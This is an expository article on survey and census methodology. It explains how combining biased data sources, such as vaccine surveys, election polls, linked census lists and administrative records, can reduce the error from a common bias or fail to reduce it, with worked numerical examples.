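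### The same comparison in India

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands*, compared the Indian version of the Facebook survey and a telephone survey by the Indian polling organisation CVoter with the government's vaccination records for May to September 2021. Both surveys overestimated vaccination throughout. The median error was 39 percentage points for the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses a week, and 16 for the telephone survey, which had 2,700. Pooling the two in proportion to their size would have given an error of about 37 points, and weighting them equally would have given about 27.5.

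The Facebook survey's gaps were easy to see. Only 40 per cent of Indian adults were active Facebook users, and three-quarters of those users were men. After weighting, 74 per cent of respondents had a college education, compared with 13 per cent of adults in the census. The telephone survey is more worrying because checking its demographic profile alone would have revealed little wrong. It was a probability sample, and its weighted respondents matched the census almost exactly on education and on the share living in cities, yet its estimate was still 16 points too high.

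Yang and colleagues then tested whether the Facebook survey measured changes in uptake better than the level of uptake. In the United States, its median error was 12.8 points for the level but only 0.7 points for the change from one week to the next. In India, the corresponding errors were 39 and 0.3 points. These results support Reinhart and Tibshirani, but small weekly errors can accumulate. If the American survey erred by 0.7 points in the same direction every week, it would misstate the total change over the 14 weeks of the comparison by about 10 points. The Indian survey was at least 25 points too high throughout, but its bias changed slowly, so it tracked weekly changes more closely than the American survey did.

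The US survey was also better at measuring the gap between men and women, with a median error of about 3 points. It overestimated uptake in both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other removed most of the shared error. Whether a pool of biased sources is usable therefore depends on what the analyst wants to calculate, because a bias shared by all the sources can cancel out in a difference between two groups or two dates if it affects both equally.

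### Online panels that erred the other way

Some online surveys underestimated vaccine uptake. Bradley and colleagues also looked at three polls that used commercial online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. The Harris Poll and Morning Consult estimates were too low, and by May so were those from Data for Progress, though by less. Averaging Harris with Delphi-Facebook would have cancelled some of the error in each.

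The errors probably cancelled because of how the panels worded their questions, not because the panels reached people whom Facebook missed. Harris asked people about their "mindset" towards getting a vaccine when it became available to them, and listed having already received one as the last option. YouGov, another online pollster, tested a similar wording against a direct question in one poll. The results differed by about 14 points, and the direct question came closer to the CDC's figure. Morning Consult's question did not mention "at least one dose", so some people who were waiting for their second may have answered no. In an average with Delphi-Facebook, a badly worded question would have offset an unrepresentative sample. If Harris had improved its question, the average might have become less accurate.

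Panels can also overlap, because polling firms buy respondents from outside suppliers. Data for Progress used a supplier called Lucid, but Harris did not specify one, so outsiders could not check whether the two polls shared respondents. If they did, their errors would not have been independent.

### Averages of election polls

Elections provide hundreds of comparisons, whereas vaccine uptake is one quantity in one year. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor from 1998 to 2014. The typical error in the Republican share of the two-party vote was 3.5 points, about twice what the pollsters' stated margins of error implied. This ratio describes those polls and is not a general rule, as a co-author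 agreed in a discussion on the blog series *Survey Statistics* (2026).

The study splits each poll's error into a part shared by all polls of that election and a part that varies between polls. The varying part includes sampling error and differences between polling firms. The table gives the average of each part, ignoring the direction of the shared error.

| Type of election | Error common to the polls | Spread between polls |
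|---|---|---|
| Senate | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Governor | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |
| President, by state | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues ran the same analysis on simulated polls with no bias and got a common error of only 0.2 points, so the method accounts for little of the common error they found in real polls.

With these figures, the earlier formula for averaging sources with a common bias gives a typical error in a Senate race of about 3.5 points for one poll and 2.3 for an average of ten. That is a reduction of about a third, but the error cannot fall below 2.1 however many polls are averaged. The calculation is rough because it treats every election as having the average common error. Still, it shows that pooling polls is worthwhile even though much of the error remains.

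Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that competing firms make the same error because they have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for nonresponse in similar ways. Unexpectedly high turnout in one group then affects all their results. Across all 608 elections, the errors were centred near zero, favouring neither party, so a pollster could not have removed the common error by subtracting a constant. Within a state, however, the error tended to recur in the same year's contests for other offices, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50.

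Some apparent polling error could come from voters changing their minds after the poll. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, allowed for this with a model in which support drifts from day to day and ends at the election result. They concluded that earlier estimates of the common error were too large by about 10 per cent for presidential elections and 25 per cent for Senate elections. Reducing the Senate estimate by a quarter would still leave a common error of about 1.6 points. In the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, they found that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points.

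Polls can have a common error even without a coverage gap. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the unusually large common error in 2016 to the high number of undecided voters. Pollsters can interview these voters and still not know how they will vote, so adding a poll with better coverage would not solve the problem.

Averaging national polls reduces error more in some elections than in others. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives two figures for each presidential election since 2000. The first is the average error of the individual polls, ignoring direction. The second is the error of the average of all the polls, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. Both figures measure error in the margin between the candidates, which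 is about twice as large as the error in one candidate's share.

| Election | Average error of a single poll | Error of the average of all polls | Party overstated by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | 3.3 | Republican |
| 2004 | 2.3 | 1.4 | Democratic |
| 2008 | 2.2 | 0.1 | Republican |
| 2012 | 3.1 | 3.0 | Republican |
| 2016 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Democratic |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 3.7 | Democratic |
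| 2024 | 2.6 | 2.5 | Democratic |

The polls' errors cancelled almost completely in 2008 but hardly at all in 2012 and 2024, when averaging the polls was barely more accurate than picking one at random. The average was never worse than the typical poll, but before the votes were counted, nobody could have told from the average alone how accurate it was.

The 2020 polls are a useful test of whether averaging polls that use different methods reduces bias. Pollsters drew their samples from randomly dialled telephone numbers, voter registration lists and online recruitment. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that polls overstated the Democratic margin by similar amounts on average, whichever sampling or interviewing method they used.

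Clinton and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Late-deciding voters had not swung to the Republicans. Failure to weight for education was a suspected fault in 2016, but most polls had now weighted for it. Trump supporters also did not seem to be hiding their views from interviewers, since the error appeared in online polls too and was larger in contests where Trump was not a candidate. They think at least part of the error came from people who did not respond. Republicans who respond to polls may differ from Republicans who refuse, so a poll could contain the right number of Republicans and still understate the Republican vote. A different list of telephone numbers would not help if the same people hang up. The task force could not test this explanation, because nobody knew how the people who refused had voted.

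In 2024 the polls agreed so closely that some observers suspected firms of herding, or adjusting their results to match their competitors'. Pasek and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it. They think the results more likely converged because more firms had begun to use political information, such as how people voted last time, in sampling and weighting. Sources can therefore agree because they use the same method, even if nobody copies anyone else. The polls agreed much less about particular groups, with widely different margins among Hispanic voters despite similar national totals.

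Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024. This may be because their polls lean Republican, which helps when the average poll leans Democratic. They had no advantage in 2022, when the average poll did not lean Democratic. Adding a source with the opposite bias improves a pool only while the other sources are still biased the other way, as with the badly worded vaccine questions.

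Polls overstated support for the Democrats in three presidential elections in a row, but their average error in the 2018 and 2022 midterms was less than 1 point. The task force points out that many presidential-year voters skip the midterms, and that some of them are hard to reach. If this explains the difference, much the same pollsters were missing the same kinds of voters in both types of election, which biased their presidential polls but did little harm in the midterms because the target population had changed.

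### What a known answer leaves open

An outside reference can itself be wrong. Late reports raised the CDC's published vaccination totals by 5 to 6 per cent. Bradley and colleagues used revised figures, and also repeated their analysis assuming that these were still wrong by up to 10 per cent in either direction. In late March, when the CDC's figure was 35.2 per cent, an error of that size would have been about 3.5 points, far too small to explain the 11-point error in the large Delphi-Facebook survey. The small Axios-Ipsos survey differed from the CDC by only about 1 point that week, but the CDC figure was not precise enough to confirm that the survey was right.

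The comparison also measures only the total error, so it can miss separate errors that cancel out. *Big data, big problems* gives an invented example in which half of a population is vaccinated but only vaccinated people respond to the survey. Half of them misread the question and answer no. The survey reports the correct rate, 50 per cent, even though it missed half the population and recorded half its answers wrongly. An analyst who checked it against the true rate would find no error and might give the survey a large weight in a pool, where it could bias the estimates for any other question.

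Most survey questions have no outside figure to check against, because people run surveys largely to learn things that nobody has counted. A source that does well on a countable quantity may do badly on the others. During the vaccine campaign, governments also wanted to know how many unvaccinated adults were willing to get a vaccine and how many were hesitant. Every adult is either vaccinated, willing or hesitant, so a survey that overestimates the vaccinated must underestimate at least one of the other groups. Nobody could tell which from the CDC's count. Bradley and colleagues calculate that if the large surveys had mainly missed hesitant people, the true rate of hesitancy in May 2021 was about 31 to 33 per cent, almost double what the surveys reported. If they had mainly missed willing people who were having trouble getting a vaccine, hesitancy was about as reported, and as many as 21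 per cent of adults were still waiting for a dose. A government would need to persuade people in the first case and open more clinics in the second.

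## Linked census records and the people missing from several sources

A known total, such as a count of vaccine doses, gives the size of a survey's error but does not identify the people the survey left out. Census officials can learn more by linking two lists, which means searching one list for each person on the other using details such as name, date of birth and address. This sorts the population into people on both lists, people on only one and people missing from both. Officials can count the first two groups but have to estimate the size of the third.

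### Estimating the people in neither list

The usual method is the dual-system estimator, which the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) sets out. It assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being in one has no bearing on a person's chance of being in the other. One list should then contain the same share of the other list's people as it does of the whole population. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, $m$ people are in both and the population is $N$, then

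$$\frac{m}{n_1} = \frac{n_2}{N}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a census and a follow-up survey each record 900 of the 1,000 people in a town. If the two sources are independent, the survey will include 90 per cent of the people in the census, or 810, and the formula gives 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. Together, the census and survey record 990 people, and the formula correctly adds the 10 whom both missed.

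Now suppose the survey tends to miss the same people as the census, so 850 people are in both. The formula gives 900 × 900 / 850, or about 953.

| | Independent | Tending to miss the same people |
|---|---|---|
| In both | 810 | 850 |
| Only in the census | 90 | 50 |
| Only in the survey | 90 | 50 |
| In neither, in truth | 10 | 50 |
| In neither, by the formula | 10 | 3 |
| Estimated population | 1,000 | 953 |

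The census missed 100 people, but the formula gives an estimate of 53. This is correlation bias, the error that arises when people missing from one source are more likely than others to be missing from another. An official would have little reason to suspect it, because the survey now includes 94 per cent of the people in the census instead of 90 per cent, and the larger overlap looks like better coverage.

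The figure of 953 could be the number of townspeople within reach of the two operations. If neither operation could reach the other 47, and each independently recorded 900 of the 953, about 850 people would be in both. The formula would then correctly estimate the number of people within reach but leave out the 47.

Statisticians keep the census and its follow-up survey separate to make their independence more plausible. The US Census Bureau sends staff to compile a new list of homes for the survey, because a survey that reused the census's address file would miss every home that file omits.

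They also apply the formula separately to different groups, because two lists can be correlated without influencing each other. Suppose 800 of the townspeople are easy to reach and each operation records 95 per cent of them, while 200 are hard to reach and each records 70 per cent. Each operation still records 900 people (760 + 140), but 820 are in both (722 + 98), so the formula gives 988 rather than 1,000. Applying it to each group separately gives the correct totals, 760 × 760 / 722 = 800 and 140 × 140 / 98 = 200.

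The bureau groups people by characteristics such as race, ethnicity and whether they own or rent their home, and more recently has used a regression model for the same purpose. But the method still requires independence within each group (*Using Ethnographic Data to Evaluate Dual System Estimates*, 2007). If tenants who distrust the government avoid both operations, separating tenants from owners will not remove the correlation, and the census does not ask about trust in government.

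Linking errors also affect the estimate. If the analyst missed 40 of the 850 people who appear in both lists, the number of matches would fall to 810 and the formula would give 1,000. That total would be correct, but only because the missed matches offset another error.

### The undercount of young children

The US Census Bureau exposed this bias in the 2020 census by checking it against a separate survey, the Post-Enumeration Survey. The bureau selected a sample of blocks, asked residents who had lived there on 1 April and looked for those people in the census. From the matches, it estimated the net undercount, which is the number of people the census missed minus the number it counted twice or by mistake. The national net undercount was 0.24 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out, including an undercount of 4.99 per cent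 for Hispanic people and an overcount of 1.64 per cent for non-Hispanic white people.

The bureau also has an estimate that does not depend on finding people at home, which adds up registered births, subtracts deaths and allows for migration. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports that, for children aged 0 to 4, the follow-up survey found a net undercount of 2.79 per cent, while the second method gave 5.4 per cent. In 2010 the figures were 0.72 and 4.6 per cent. The follow-up survey therefore detected about half of the undercount in 2020 and less than a sixth of it in 2010.

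The birth records deserve more trust here because registration is nearly complete and few children under five have died or moved between countries. According to the National Academies, the U.S. Census Bureau's alternative assumptions about births and migration changed the result by less than a percentage point for any age under 20. The bureau's *Census Bureau Expands Focus on Improving Data for Young Children* attributes the discrepancy to correlation bias, meaning that some of the people missing from the census are also more likely to be missing from the follow-up survey.

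The two methods may also disagree because they cover different populations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Similarities and Differences Between the 2020 Demographic Analysis and Post-Enumeration Survey* notes that the follow-up survey covers only households and excludes remote parts of Alaska, while the birth-based estimate covers all residents. This probably explains a disagreement about people aged 18 to 29, many of whom live in college dormitories that the survey leaves out. Few children under five live in dormitories or other institutions, so the difference in coverage cannot explain much of the disagreement about them.

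The bureau reports that young children also have lower coverage than other age groups in three of its other surveys, including the Current Population Survey and the much larger American Community Survey. Pooling these surveys with the census would not have solved the problem, because all four sources under-represent the same children.

Fernandez, Shattuck and Noon (2018), in *The Use of Administrative Records and the American Community Survey*, looked for the reasons by linking the 2010 census to tax, benefit, housing and other files. The files contained 20.1 million children under five, and the researchers could not find 19.8 per cent of them, or about 4 million, in the census. About 2.2 million of those 4 million had an address precise enough to check. For 78.5 per cent of the children with such an address, the census had included the home but apparently left out the child. Some of these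 children may have been on the form with too little detail to link.

If most of these children really were left off a completed form, a fresh list of addresses would do little to find them, though it would help where a whole building is missing. A grandmother may be unsure whether to count a grandchild who stays with her part of the week, and she may give the next interviewer the same answer. Fernandez and colleagues found that children were more likely to be missing from the census if they were the grandchild or another relative of the person listed first on the form, or lived in a large or poor household.

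Their data also contain fairly direct evidence of correlation. They found census records for about 91 per cent of the children who were in both the administrative files and the American Community Survey, compared with 80.2 per cent of all the children in the files. They infer that families who take part in surveys are more likely to take part in the census. Linking may exaggerate the difference, since a family that gives full names and birth dates in a survey probably gives them in the census too, which makes its records easier to match.

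It is less clear whether the administrative files fill the gap. They contained 20.1 million children and the census 20.2 million, both about a million short of the birth-based estimate of 21.2 million. But the two sources did not cover all the same children. Nearly a tenth of the children in the census had too little identifying information to link, and even if all of them matched a child in the files, about 2 million children in the files would still be missing from the census.

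Adding those 2 million to the census total would give 22.2 million, a million more than the birth records imply. The combined list must therefore contain some duplicates, failed links or children who should not be there. It could also be missing children, because the files have trouble covering infants, whose parents may not yet have applied for a benefit or filed a tax return that names them. The children whom Fernandez and colleagues could not link were also disproportionately from the groups that the census most often misses. Hispanic children, for example, made up 33.3 per cent of the unlinked census children and 24.5 per cent of the linked ones.

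### A gap that administrative records helped to fill

Records have been more useful for counting another group, noncitizens. *Noncitizen Coverage and Its Effects on U.S. Population Statistics* (Brown, Heggeness and Murray-Close, 2023) estimated the US population on 1 April 2020 from 31 sources, nearly all of them government files. These included tax, visa and benefit records, and several sources on noncitizens that nobody had used for a national population estimate before.

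Stacking the files would have counted many people several times. The Census Bureau gave each person with a Social Security or taxpayer number an anonymous identifier that was the same in every file. It also grouped records without such a number that seemed to belong to the same person, and gave each group its own identifier. Brown and colleagues then counted each identifier once. If someone had several addresses in the files, a statistical model estimated the chance that the person lived at each, with the chances summing to one, like multiplicity weights. The researchers also added young children through their parents' records and birth information, and removed people recorded as having died or left the country.

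The linked administrative records contained 341.6 million people, 3.0 per cent more than the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Real-Time 2020 Administrative Record Census Simulation* describes an earlier version, produced before some late files had arrived, that was 2.3 per cent above the census. Nearly all of the extra people were noncitizens. The records contained 308.7 million citizens, almost exactly the number in the American Community Survey, but 32.5 million noncitizens, compared with 21.5 million in that survey.

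Brown and colleagues linked 82.3 per cent of the citizens in the records to someone in the census, but only 40.9 per cent of the noncitizens. A failed link does not prove that a person is missing from the census, because millions of census entries lack the details needed for linking. To allow for this, they compared the unlinked people in the two sources by age, sex, Hispanic origin and county. They estimated that 6.4 million noncitizens in the records were absent from the census, including 3.6 million whose legal status was unknown.

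Many of these people seem to have lived at addresses missing from the census's file, where the bureau generally makes no attempt to count people. Brown and colleagues could not link the addresses of 19.8 per cent of noncitizens to any address where the bureau had tried to collect a response, compared with 5.7 per cent of citizens. The difference between the records and the census was especially wide in the Texas border counties with many *colonias*, immigrant settlements with irregular housing and addresses. A source with a different frame could help cover noncitizens at unlisted addresses. Young children, by contrast, mostly went missing from homes that the census had reached.

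The follow-up survey and the middle birth-based estimate both implied that the census total was within half a per cent of the true population. Brown and colleagues explain that this agreement was weak evidence because, for people born abroad, all the official estimates depended mainly on surveys or censuses, so their errors may have been correlated.

| Estimate for 1 April 2020 | Millions of people | Main source for people born abroad |
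|---|---|---|
| Census | 331.4 | Census forms and interviews |
| Official population estimates, updated from the 2010 census | 329.5 | 2010 census and American Community Survey |
| Birth-based estimate, high version | 335.5 | American Community Survey, for people under 75 |
| 31-source estimate | 341.6 | Administrative records |

The estimates were also connected to each other. The American Community Survey adjusts its results to match the official population estimates, which use that survey to estimate immigration. An error in one could therefore pass to the other and make them agree. The follow-up survey had a separate list of addresses, but Brown and colleagues suspect that people who refuse the census also refuse the follow-up, and that a concealed home is as hard to find the second time.

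The birth-based estimate is thus a strong reference for toddlers but a weak one for adult immigrants, who are not in the country's birth registers. An analyst who had seen the undercount of children detected this way might reasonably have trusted the estimate for everyone else.

The records could include people whom surveys had missed, because those people had other reasons to be in them. In focus groups before the census, participants said that undocumented immigrants feared officials would use their answers for immigration enforcement. Another survey, however well run, would have met the same fear. But about 64 per cent of the noncitizens with unknown legal status in the records had filed a tax return. Brown and colleagues suggest that an important reason for filing is to document residence in case a future reform offers a path to citizenship.

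### Doubts about the 31-source count

The records may include people who should not be counted. Someone who filed a tax return in 2019 might have left the country by April 2020, and the files do not record every departure. Death records are incomplete for people without Social Security numbers, and a person with two identifiers would be counted twice.

The figures for temporary visa holders look the least reliable. The records contained 7.0 million of them, more than twice the estimate of the Department of Homeland Security, which uses a statistical model to allow for unrecorded departures. Brown and colleagues could link about 3.0 million of these visa holders to the census, which is close to the department's total, so many of the others may have left the country.

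The evidence is stronger for noncitizens with unknown legal status. The records contained 11.7 million, close to the department's estimate of 11.4 million, but only 1.8 million linked directly to the census, or 3.1 million under looser rules. Most undocumented immigrants have lived in the country for many years and are unlikely to have left between their last record and census day. The census probably missed millions of noncitizens, but the full surplus of 10.2 million people is much less certain.

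The records also have gaps. The researchers had driving licence data from only five states, and an undocumented immigrant who crossed the border without inspection and never dealt with an agency might be in none of the files. The census contained 1.5 million people who seemed eligible for the 31-source count but were missing from it. About 20 per cent of the people found only in the census were Hispanic and aged 25 to 64, compared with 8 per cent of the people known to be in both. The records had added more people in this group than in any other, so they improved its coverage but still under-represented it. Some people in this group are probably missing from both the census and the records.

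Addresses are another weakness because, as the National Academies explain, agencies define households for their own purposes. A tax return can leave out a relative in the house who is not a dependant, or include a child who lives elsewhere for part of the year. Brown and Murray-Close (2024), in *A Census Simulation Integrating Administrative and Survey-Collected Data*, found that the records and the census disagreed about the address of 16.3 per cent of the people who were in both. A combined list can therefore improve the national total and still put many people in the wrong town.

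That project also shows how much the rules for linking affect who is counted. Its file drew on more than 20 sources but included only people whose identity the bureau could verify, which in practice required a Social Security or taxpayer number. The file contained 329.4 million people, slightly fewer than the census and about 12 million fewer than the 31-source count. The two files differ in other ways, so the identity rule may not explain all of the 12 million. But such a rule works like a frame, because it excludes anyone without a number regardless of how many sources are used.

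Brown and Murray-Close then added the people they could verify in the census but could not find in the file, which raised the total to 336.0 million. So each source contributed people the other lacked. Some countries combine sources officially, as Uruguay did when it used administrative records to complete its 2023 census. To avoid counting people twice, however, Brown and Murray-Close had to set aside 54.9 million census records they could not verify, about a sixth of the census. Some of those people were surely in the file already and others were not, but the data were not enough to tell which.

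### More than two lists

A third list can reveal whether two others are correlated. Suppose a health register contains a random half of the population in the town where 850 people are in both the census and the survey and 50 are in neither. Among the 500 people in the register, the analyst will find 425 in both the census and the survey, 25 only in the census, 25 only in the survey and 25 in neither. The census and survey alone could not reveal those last 25. Outside the register, the analyst can see 425 people in both, 25 only in the census and 25 only in the survey. If the pattern is the same there, another 25 people must be missing from all three lists, and the estimated population is the correct 1,000.

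van der Heijden, Cruyff and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple system estimation using covariates having missing values and measurement error*, did this with real lists from New Zealand. They began with the 2013 census and a national health register, which together contained about 4.38 million people. With only two lists they could not estimate the correlation between them, so they had to assume independence among people with the same recorded ethnicity. The model estimated that about 6,300 people were missing from both, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the population was only about 330 people wide.

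The analysts then added a register of births since 1998. It contained only about 1,100 people who were in neither the census nor the health register, but it let the analysts see that being in one of those two sources was strongly correlated with being in the other. Among people whom the birth register recorded as not Māori, the odds of being in the health register were about seven times as high for those in the census as for those outside it. The estimated number of people missing from every list rose from 6,300 to 40,868. The new population estimate was about 36,000 higher than the old one and far outside the old estimate's confidence interval.

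A fourth list, of students in tertiary education, provided a partial check. It contained about 23,600 people who were in none of the other three, more than half the number that the three-list model had estimated were missing. With the fourth list added, the model estimated that 20,972 people were still missing. The total population estimate rose by less than 4,000, which suggests that the three-list model had been roughly right. But when van der Heijden and colleagues dropped the census and used only the three administrative registers, the estimate fell by almost 18,000, again by more than the confidence interval allowed. All of these models also assume that records are linked perfectly and that the data include nobody who should not be there.

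| Lists used | People in at least one | Estimated missing from all | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, health | 4,377,300 | about 6,300 | 4,383,575 |
| Census, health, births | 4,378,377 | 40,868 | 4,419,245 |
| Census, health, births, education | 4,401,990 | 20,972 | 4,422,962 |
| Health, births, education | 4,378,716 | 26,513 | 4,405,229 |

The third list helps only if what analysts learn from it about the other two also holds for people outside it. In New Zealand, the birth register covered nobody older than about 14, so the analysts had to apply a pattern found among children to adults. They argue that this is harmless if at least one of the other lists covers all ages about equally well, or if the model allows for correlation between the census and the health register. Both are conditions on the model, and the counts cannot confirm that the model describes people missing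 from every list.

Suppose the assumption fails in the town because the 50 people missing from both the census and the survey also cannot appear in the health register, which contains a random half of the other 950. The analyst will again see groups of 425, 25 and 25 inside the register, but this time nobody in it will be missing from both of the other lists. The analyst will naturally conclude that nobody outside the register is missing from both either, and will estimate the population at 950, slightly worse than the 953 from two lists.

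Adding lists does not remove the need to estimate how many people are missing from all of them. With $K$ lists, each person has one of $2^K$ possible patterns of presence and absence, and the analyst can count the people in each pattern except absence from every list. Three lists give seven of the eight counts, and ten lists give 1,023 of 1,024. More lists let the analyst model more complicated correlations among the people in the data, but two models can fit all 1,023 counts equally well and still give different estimates of the last one. Choosing between them requires an assumption that those lists cannot test.

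An outside population total can show how many people the lists miss. If the analyst in the town knew that 1,000 people lived there, subtracting the 950 in the lists would show that 50 were missing, but not their names or opinions. Birth records come close to providing such a total for young children, but are much less useful for describing them. The bureau's estimates for Hispanic children under five ranged from a slight overcount to an undercount of 14 per cent, mainly because of different rules for deciding which births were Hispanic. No comparable register exists for undocumented adults who avoid both surveys and government agencies.

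## Combinations designed or adjusted to fill a gap

The case for combining data is strongest when statisticians know in advance whom one source misses and can design a second source to reach those people. A 1997 US survey shows how much a small, well-chosen addition can reduce bias.

### Interviewing the homes without telephones

The National Survey of America's Families studied Americans under 65. Its designers most wanted reliable figures on children in low-income families, nationally and in each of 13 states. A family counted as low-income if its income was below twice the official poverty threshold. Lohr describes two ways they could find these families. Interviewers could visit a random sample of homes, but only about one family in eight would have both children and a low income, so many costly visits would be fruitless. Dialling random telephone numbers was much cheaper, but it would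 miss the roughly 20 per cent of families in poverty that had no telephone.

The designers found most families by dialling random numbers. Staff also visited a separate sample of homes and asked whether the household had a working telephone. Only households without one went on to a full interview. Each household was therefore eligible for only one sample, and the survey needed no multiplicity weights. The visiting staff brought a mobile phone so that the same telephone interviewers could question everyone in the same way.

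Only 1,488 of the 44,461 households came from the visits. In the telephone sample, 38.6 per cent of children lived in low-income households, compared with 93.4 per cent in the homes without telephones. Combining the samples gave 42.2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 points. These figures imply that about 6.6 per cent of children had no telephone at home, so the coverage bias of the telephone sample was 0.066 × (38.6 − 93.4), or −3.6 points. Doubling the almost 43,000 telephone interviews would have left the estimate close to 38.6 per cent.

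The correction also depended on weighting. The visits supplied 3.3 per cent of the households but were weighted to represent about twice that share of the children. Without this extra weight, they would have corrected roughly half of the error.

For many other questions the visits hardly changed the result, but Lohr points out that nobody could have known this without them. H. O. Hartley, who published the first rigorous theory of such designs in 1962, made a similar argument to a critic who wanted to compare the designs with the cheap, incomplete source alone. He wrote that if nobody knows how biased the cheap source is, adding the second is "an economical method of measuring this bias and eliminating it".

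### The conditions for an unbiased combination

Lohr lists six assumptions that make a combination of this kind unbiased. The 1997 survey did not meet all of them.

| Assumption | The 1997 survey |
|---|---|
| The sources together can reach the whole target population | Broken: the designers left some areas out of the visits |
| Each source is a random sample from its frame | Partly broken: the designers drew random samples, but many households did not respond |
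| The samples are independent of each other | Met |
| Statisticians know which frames contain each person in the data | Uncertain: this depended on what households said about telephones |
| Each sample gives an unbiased estimate for every group it covers | Uncertain, because of nonresponse |
| A person would give the same answer in either sample | Plausible, but nobody could check |

The designers had skipped areas where nearly every home had a telephone to save money. According to the 1990 census, these areas contained less than a tenth of each state's homes without telephones, but later data suggested that the share was higher. The response rate for children was 65 per cent in the telephone sample and 84 per cent in the visits. Statisticians weighted the data to compensate for both problems, and a separate study found little sign of remaining nonresponse bias. The survey was still useful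 because it filled such a large gap.

Errors about who belongs to which source can do more damage. In this survey, interviewers did not interview a family in person if it wrongly claimed to have a telephone, and they could not phone it, so it was missing from both samples. A family that wrongly denied having a telephone could enter both samples, and it made the homes without telephones look better off than they were. The telephone interviewers asked the visited households about telephones a second time and excluded another 7 per cent. But nobody rechecked the households that had said at the door that they had a telephone. Lohr thinks this may partly explain why the visits found fewer homes without telephones than expected.

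The resulting bias can be as large as the bias the combination was meant to remove. Kim and Tam (2020), in *Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data*, simulated a population of 10,000 people in two equal groups with different average answers. They also simulated a file that held two-thirds of one group and one-third of the other. They then drew a random sample of the whole population, but had to guess which people in the sample were also in the file.

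The best guess is that the file contains everyone in the well-covered group and nobody in the poorly covered group, which is wrong for a third of people. The people missing from the file then all seem to come from the poorly covered group, although a third of them belong to the well-covered one. The file's average alone was wrong by 0.14. The combined estimate was wrong by 0.12 in the opposite direction, and doubling the random sample to 2,000 people did not help.

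Kim and Tam removed this bias while keeping the yes-or-no guesses. They used only the file's records from the well-covered group and weighted each by the inverse of its estimated probability of being in the file, so that these records represented the whole group. But the combined estimate was only slightly more precise than the one from the random sample alone, with a standard error of 0.035 against 0.037. Perfect knowledge of who was in the file would have lowered it to 0.024, so most of the possible gain in precision depended on having that knowledge.

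A large source may also be biased for the people it does reach. Lepkowski and Groves (1986, cited by Lohr) calculated how to divide a budget between a complete but expensive sample of areas and a cheaper telephone sample. The telephone sample's best share of the budget shrank as its bias grew, and reached zero when the bias was 9 per cent of the percentage being estimated.

### Predicting the missing group from the others

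Visits are expensive, so a statistician may prefer to predict the missing answers from those already collected. Lohr tested this with the 1997 survey. She treated the incomes of families without telephones as unknown, fitted models to the households with telephones, and applied them to the children in households without. A model that used only race predicted that 30.5 per cent of these children lived in low-income households, which is lower than the rate among children in households with telephones. When she added whether the child had a single parent, the prediction rose to 51.9 per cent, still well below the measured figure of 93.4 per cent.

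Such predictions would have done little to correct the national estimate. If children without telephones are 6.6 per cent of the total, the race model moves the estimate in the wrong direction, from 38.6 to about 38.1 per cent. The model that includes single parents raises it to about 39.5, still well below 42.2.

Both models were crude, since they assigned each child to whichever income category was more likely. But when Lohr used the average rate in each group instead, the figures were still far below 93.4. She found no model without income variables that predicted well, because lacking a telephone was itself a strong sign of poverty, and a sample in which everyone has a telephone contains no information about that link. Families of the same race and with the same number of parents can still differ in whether they can afford a telephone.

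The telephone sample shows how race and family structure relate to income among people with telephones. Applying that pattern to people without telephones assumes it holds for them too, and only data from them can test this. Without the visits, nobody could have detected the error. Lohr therefore suggests interviewing at least a small sample of the people a source misses, even if only to check a model.

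### Sampling only the people a source misses

A model trained on covered people can still be useful if a sample of the missing people corrects it. Hyllienmark and Strandell (2026), in *Model Assisted Data Integration*, propose a method of this kind for Statistics Sweden. It extends an estimator by Kim and Tam that counts the people in a large source as they are and uses a random sample only for the rest. Hyllienmark and Strandell draw the whole random sample from people who are not in the large source, and estimate the population total as

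$$\hat{T} = \sum_{\text{in the source}} y_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{missing}} \hat{y}_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{sampled}} \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is a person's true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $\pi_i$ is the person's chance of selection into the sample.

In the hypothetical town, a source covers 800 of the 1,000 people and contains 400 yes answers. A model trained on it would predict that half of the other 200 people say yes, which adds 100. A random sample of 50 of those 200 would contain about 40 yes answers, but the model predicted 25. Each sampled person stands for four people, so the correction is 15 × 4 = 60. The total is 560, which is correct even though the model was wrong, since a bad model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

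Hyllienmark and Strandell tested the method on incomes from the Swedish tax register. They simulated a source that contained 70 per cent of a population of 9,838 people, with high earners more likely to be included. The average income was 350,037 kronor in the source and 206,584 among the people it missed, so the source alone overstated the true average by 14 per cent. An ordinary random sample of 100 people from the whole population had a typical error of 6.7 per cent. Combining the unadjusted source with a sample of 100 of the people it missed reduced the typical error to 1.9 per cent, and adding the corrected predictions reduced it to 0.2 per cent.

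The last improvement is probably unusual, because the model could use ten tax variables for every person in the population. Most of the reduction came from targeting the sample at the gap.

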